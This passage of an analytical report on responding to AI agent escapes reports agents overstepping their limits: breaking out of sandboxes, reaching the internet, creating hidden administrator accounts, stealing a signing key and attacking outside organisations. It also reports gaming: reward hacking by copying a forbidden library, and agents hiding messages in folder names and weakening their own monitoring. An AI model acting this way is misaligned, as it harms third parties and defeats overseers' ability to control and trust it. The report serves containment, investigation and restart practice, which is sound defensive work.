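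Zhang and colleagues say they care more about fire-resistant buildings than about fire escapes, and their suggestions for the response phase are brief. Of their measures, the direct channel would have helped most in the Medicare case, because a developer that already has the Australian Signals Directorate's night-time number doesn't need to look for an address on an agency's website.

### The case for waiting

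One good reason to delay telling people about a flaw is that describing it before anyone has repaired it helps other attackers. That is a reason to delay publication, but a weak reason to delay telling the owner of the flawed system, who is the person most able to repair it. OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, did not name the package store's software. OpenAI named it a week later, after reporting the flaw to JFrog. Tom's Hardware says that OpenAI's process for publishing incidents puts cases involving third parties on a "Slow Track", which makes sense as long as private warnings aren't delayed too.

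Another worry is false alarms. Suppose a false warning costs the recipient $5,000 in staff time, and a true one prevents half of a $1 million loss. Under the earlier rule for deciding when to act, the warning is worthwhile if the chance that it is true exceeds 1 per cent. But people would eventually learn to ignore warnings if many were false, so the caller should say how sure it is. "We found your credentials and don't yet know how they got here" is accurate and gives the owner enough information to act.

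Early public statements are more likely to be wrong than private warnings, and they attract questions that nobody can answer yet. OpenAI's first disclosure, for example, gave a motive for the attack that METR's study later called into question. Within days, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was dodging journalists' questions because the company was still investigating (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Still, silence would probably not have been better, because Hugging Face's users already knew about the attack and did not know who was behind it. The best a company can do is probably to release a short first statement that separates facts from guesses and promises a full report.

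Legal risk is the hardest objection to answer. A company that reports its own agent's break-in supplies evidence against itself, as the Australian inquiry and California's lawsuit show. Under the EU Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this would not bind a prosecutor in Australia. Legal risk also makes a blameless review difficult, because employees who fear prosecution will say less.

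Governments could reduce the legal risk of reporting by promising lighter treatment to companies that report quickly. Until they do, a company's lawyers have reason to be careful. But most of the legal risk comes from the break-in itself, which the victim may discover anyway from its own logs. In Australia, OpenAI faced both an inquiry and complaints about delay. A responder can phone the victim to say which passwords to change while lawyers check the wording of a formal notice.

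## Checking that containment held and deciding to restart

Alerts usually stop after a shutdown, but this doesn't prove that containment held. They can also stop because nobody has given the system any work, because the monitoring failed too, or because the only surviving copy runs once a week. Teams are especially likely to mistake the lack of alerts for success when researchers are waiting to get their machines back.

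OpenAI brought a rebuilt version of its package store online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts that day to reach outside addresses through it. Less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were using the store to reach the internet. The three failures were weak evidence of containment, because if each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, all three would still fail 86 per cent of the time.

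### How much a quiet period is worth

The value of silence depends on how likely a leftover copy, account or program is to show itself. Let p be the chance, before anyone waits, that something dangerous remains. Let d be the chance that it would appear in the logs on any one day. After n quiet days, the chance that it is still there is:

p × (1 − d)^n / (p × (1 − d)^n + 1 − p)

The table assumes that p is 20 per cent, and all its figures are invented.

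| Chance that a leftover shows itself each day | After 1 quiet day | After 7 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 2% | under 0.001% |
| 3% | 19.5% | 17% | 9% |
| 0%, because the logs don't cover it | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Monitoring reveals a busy leftover within a week or so. The checkpoint that OpenAI found on 29 July had little traffic, so it probably belonged nearer the second row. Waiting is also expensive because the machines sit idle. Responders will usually learn more from a day of searching for leftovers and attacking the new barriers than from a month of monitoring that shows no activity.

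### Evidence worth having

Responders first need to establish whether the logs are complete and whether the system could have altered them. They also need to explain any gap in the log of a machine that was running. According to OpenAI's timeline, programs and storage that agents had created on the research cluster were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests. The timeline does not identify who deleted them. Anyone who searched the cluster that evening would have found no trace of them, so only a log kept elsewhere could show that they had existed.

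Logs also have to go back far enough to show when an incident began. OpenAI's investigators eventually found that agents had first written a file to the package store on 20 April, nearly 11 weeks before the store broke down. An organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days would have concluded that the agents began writing files there in June.

The next step is to search for leftover accounts, keys, files and copies of the model. An agent can give an account an ordinary name, so a search for suspicious items could miss it. It is safer to list everything, compare the list with what staff remember creating or have on record, and treat the rest as the agents' work. OpenAI's description of the responders' findings on 5 July mentions one unauthorised account in the store, but its later timeline lists two administrator accounts that agents created on 26 June. The rebuild may have removed both,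 but a responder who stopped looking after finding one would have missed the other.

Repairing a system means removing whatever the responders found, so anything they missed stays in place. Rebuilding means starting again on clean machines with software from a trusted source. After the July break-in, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew agents had taken over and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage. Rebuilding all of this is far more work than replacing one service, but the agents had held administrator rights throughout the cluster, so nobody could be sure the responders had found everything. A rebuild can still fail if staff copy contaminated files into it, or if the fresh software contains the same flaw.

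The last kind of evidence comes from attacking the new barriers. People who didn't make the repair should do this, since whoever made it will tend to test the routes they have already thought of. The attackers also need to know as much as the agents might have learned. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests that autumn, teams of agents received the code and configuration details of isolated copies of its infrastructure.

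Anthropic also asks outside testers to check the sandbox using the model they are about to test. The model first reads the sandbox's configuration to look for weaknesses, then tries to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The sandbox should have no internet access during this exercise and should ideally sit inside a second sandbox. One attempt is not enough if the real test will involve thousands of runs.

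### What the July repair missed

OpenAI's responders did several of these things before the hacking tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day. By the afternoon of 8 July they had a new message board. They wrote their messages in folder names instead of in files, so a search for notes like the old ones would have found nothing.

Two later discoveries showed that material from the agents' activity remained. The table lists the check most likely to have caught each problem.

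| Problem | Check | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July: agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store | A separate team attacks the store before the tests resume | Probably, given a day and a capable model |
| 8 July: agents started a new message board | Two isolated test runs try to pass each other a note by any means | Very likely |
| 19 July: agents used key material left by earlier runs | A daily comparison of the store's contents with what staff put there | Yes, if it had been routine |
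| 29 July: staff found another checkpoint of the suspect family running | A comparison of the records of every machine that serves models with the list of stopped models | Yes, perhaps on the day of the shutdown |

The first answer is only "probably" because the agents used a flaw that nobody knew about, and human testers might have needed weeks to find it. But the agents needed at most about a day of testing. OpenAI could have run the same models against the rebuilt store for a day, with the store's outside connection replaced by a fake internet.

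The responders also seem to have focused on one instance of the package store. OpenAI's timeline shows agents coordinating on a second instance on 17 June, but its account of the repair describes taking one deployment offline. There is no public record of whether anyone examined the second instance in early July.

Agents stole the store's signing key on 13 July, a week after the repair, so even a perfect search on 6 July would have found no trace of the theft. Nobody at OpenAI knew at the time that anything was wrong, so nothing prompted another search. Checks for leftovers therefore have to continue on a schedule after the incident appears to be over. Another reason for regular checks, according to OpenAI's report, is that several harmless-looking changes made over days or weeks can together open a gap.

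The forgotten checkpoint is the easiest of the four to prevent. A model can't produce output without a machine that serves it, so those machines' records are a more reliable way to see what is running than reports from the teams that own the jobs. According to OpenAI, staff "reported" the workloads shut down by 23 July. The Insider describes a newer check for models running outside Control Room, which should find a job like this one if it covers every machine.

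### More records than anyone can read

After an incident involving AI agents, investigators are more likely to have too much evidence than too little, which used to be the problem. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by its attacker. One analyst spending two minutes on each would need 587 hours to read them, or nearly 15 working weeks. OpenAI's review covered millions of runs.

Reading a random sample of the actions can show that a search has to continue, but not that it is complete. Suppose 10 of the 17,600 actions left something dangerous behind. Reading a random quarter of the 17,600 would give a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding them all. If there were only one dangerous action, the chance of finding it would be 25 per cent.

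Investigators therefore need software, in practice an AI model, to read everything. Hugging Face had to run a freely downloadable model on its own machines because commercial ones refused to analyse its logs. An organisation would do well to install such a model in advance and test it on the logs of an old incident. The model should also come from another developer, and not only because of refusals.

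### Can a suspect model help investigate itself?

The suspect model, or a close relative, may be the most capable investigator available. It may recognise a trick that other models would miss, and a laboratory can start a thousand copies of it in minutes. OpenAI used its own models to look for weaknesses in its infrastructure after July. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, read the July transcripts, but it tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

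There are three objections to using a related model to investigate a suspect system. The related model may share the suspect system's blind spots and regard the same shortcuts as reasonable. It might also conceal what it finds. Finally, the logs of an attack are full of working credentials and descriptions of flaws, which are especially risky to give to a model that may itself be unsafe.

A reasonable compromise is to follow up on any problem such a model reports, but give no weight to a report that it found nothing. If it reports a hidden account, a person can check in a minute whether the account exists, so the model doesn't need to be trustworthy, whereas nobody can confirm a report that the logs are clean without reading them. The same applies when the suspect model is used to attack new barriers. An escape proves that there is a hole, but a failure to escape may only mean that the model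 didn't try very hard.

Investigators can estimate how many dangerous actions a reader of the logs has missed by planting false entries in a copy. Suppose they plant 50 entries that resemble dangerous actions, and the reader finds 45 of them along with 18 real ones. The reader caught 90 per cent of the planted entries and probably caught a similar share of the real ones, so there were about 20 real entries and about 2 are still missing. This estimate of missed entries will be too low if the planted entries are easier to spot than the real ones, or if the reader is a model that recognises them as a test.

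Whichever model they use should work on a read-only copy of the records with the credentials removed, and should have no tools or outbound access. A second model from a different developer should read the same records, and people should look first at where the two disagree.

### Conditions for a restart

An organisation could reasonably require five things before restarting a stopped system. The last column of the table applies them to OpenAI's decision to resume hacking tests on 7 July.

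| Condition | What should satisfy it | OpenAI on 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know the cause | An account of how the system got out and why it tried | They knew how, but apparently not why |
| The route is closed and tested | A separate team has attacked the barrier and failed | They had blocked the known weak points, and no such attack is on record |
| Monitoring can stop a run | Somebody has triggered the stop on a real run and timed it | The tests ran without the monitors OpenAI now uses |
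| One named person approves | A signature from somebody who does not own the run | OpenAI has published no name |
| Lower-risk work returns first | A written order, with a pause between steps | Hacking tests returned the day after the rebuild |

Organisations will be most tempted to waive the first condition. Finding out how a system got out may take days, but finding out why it tried can take months. It seems excessive to keep everything switched off until then, so a laboratory may decide to resume work that would be safe even if the model tried again. For example, a model that escaped during a hacking test could still summarise documents with no tools or network access, but it shouldn't return to hacking tests just because the firewall has been repaired.

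Approval to restart should cover one job at a time and lapse if the model, its tools or its network connections change. OpenAI adopted a similar approach after July, deciding job by job whether a model may run again, subject to monitoring, review and restrictions on its environment, network and instructions. It did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests. The person who signs the approval should also see a list of what the investigators still don't know, because people who want to restart will tend to leave this out of their summary.

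Starting with lower-risk work lets staff test the new monitoring on real activity while a failure would do little harm. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI carried out smaller training runs and evaluations in August before it would restart its largest planned run. It also gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the secured environments. This order is sensible because some of that work is needed to decide whether the rest can return.

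Staff shouldn't read too much into a clean trial period. If 300 trial runs pass without an escape, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 run in 100 would escape, but 10,000 runs could still produce nearly 100 escapes. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, and even those would be informative only if the trial tasks were as likely to prompt an escape as the real ones.

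### Three restarts compared

OpenAI and Anthropic restarted suspect systems three times in 2026 under conditions that are at least partly public.

| | OpenAI's long-horizon model | Anthropic after its July disclosure | OpenAI after 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Staff access to one internal model | Hacking tests on unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
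| What changed first | Monitoring of entire sessions | Classifier that blocks escapes, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers | No live internet, attacks by the company's own agents, repairs to monitoring and shutdown |
| What came back | Limited staff access | Internal tests, then outside tests and most training | Training and internal use, on 1 October |
| What stayed off | Wider access | Some high-risk training environments | The model that had reached the internet |

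OpenAI disclosed the first case on 20 July, a day before its part in the Hugging Face breach. The model could work on one task for a very long time. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a commentary by an engineer who specialises in checking chips and self-driving cars, says the model was attempting the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. OpenAI's remedy suited the fault fairly well, because a monitor that covers a whole session can detect a plan whose individual steps look harmless. But when a model has just returned from suspension, somebody other than the user should probably decide whether to resume a paused session.

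Anthropic restarted the most gradually. It resumed its internal hacking tests after a brief pause, and outside tests once it had new rules for the testers. It kept higher-risk training environments paused for several weeks. At the end of August most training was running again, but some environments were waiting for a person to review them and others needed a newer version of the classifier. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the training version of the classifier to avoid encouraging this.

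Anthropic had not met every condition when it resumed, though. It was still fixing configuration mistakes it had found in its sandboxes and investigating why its models had attacked real organisations. Its later findings were more worrying than its first explanation. Blocking the actions and improving the isolation made a restart defensible, but a company that restarts before its investigation ends should be ready to stop again when the results arrive.

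OpenAI paused RL training in September after a model escaped onto the internet, following an earlier escape in July. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) describes the September escape as the second in three months. The model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful and it couldn't reach search engines directly, it looked for a way out. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then blocked the route at two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model.

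OpenAI also replaced live internet access in frontier training with stored web pages, so that models could still learn to browse. During the pause, its own agents attacked the barriers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's statement that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

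This was a much better restart than the one in July, since the company attacked its own barriers first and did not bring back the model at fault. Still, eleven days is a short time to find and repair that many holes. In the statement carried by Asianet Newsable, OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. An agent might still find a difficult route, or one that the monitors would notice. If the monitors did notice, containment would depend on the shutdown working, and the automatic shutdown had failed on 20 September. OpenAI says it improved its shutdown systems before restarting but has published no test of them. It did not announce Control Room until November.

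Outside evidence is mixed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. It is unclear whether OpenAI made the repairs before 1 October. Within days of the restart, agents doing routine coding at OpenAI weakened their own monitoring. They were not part of a training run, but the incident is a reason to doubt that the monitoring was ready.

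By December, frontier training was running without live internet access, and OpenAI's own agents were regularly attacking the barriers. OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and had not said what improvements would justify giving models in training wider access again. ITPro reports that METR would assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so outsiders may eventually be able to judge the restart.

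In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

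### When the training is at fault

Security staff can keep a dangerous model away from networks and people, but containment doesn't remove its tendency to cheat. If that tendency comes from training, someone has to change the model or stop using it.

Training can cause this kind of behaviour without anyone intending it. In one case OpenAI found, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. That reward made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs behind the main July model. In August, Altman told a journalist that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", a remark Mowshowitz quotes.

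To test directly whether learning to cheat in training leads to dangerous behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could get a reward by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and interfered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Anthropic does not claim that cheating is the only cause of such behaviour, and it chose the 80 environments because they were faulty, so a model in an ordinary training run would have much less exposure to environments like these. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that a few faulty environments are harmless.

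The organisation has three options, which differ mainly in how much work they throw away.

Rolling back means returning to a checkpoint from before the problem began. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic changed the training environments before continuing, because the model would otherwise probably have learned the same habits again. A rollback works well when staff notice a problem early. If the behaviour has grown slowly over a whole run, as it did at OpenAI, there may be no obvious checkpoint to return to.

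Retraining means correcting the tasks and rewards, then either training the model further or restarting its training from an early stage. Correcting the tasks can take longer than correcting the model. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it required every repaired environment to pass a new review before anyone could use it. Further training on an existing model is cheaper than starting again, but it may teach the model to hide a habit instead of losing it. For this reason, Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise the model's written reasoning, but it discovered that some runs had done so accidentally. Staff should therefore test a corrected model on tasks it hasn't seen, without telling it that the tests concern its past behaviour.

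Retirement is the surest option and the most expensive. It makes most sense for a research model that nobody planned to release, such as the one OpenAI decided not to resume after September. Retirement should also cover any other models built from the same checkpoint, and any smaller models trained on the suspect model's answers, which could pick up the same behavior. OpenAI now plans to check the alignment of models that it uses only to train other models.

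After retiring a model, a laboratory must decide whether to delete the weights. Researchers may need them to find out what went wrong, and Anthropic learned much of what it knows about its July incidents by rerunning the models involved. But somebody could restart any stored copy. In July OpenAI moved the suspect family into restricted storage and did not announce that it had destroyed those models. If a laboratory keeps such a model, it should set a date for deleting it and name the person who may postpone the deletion.
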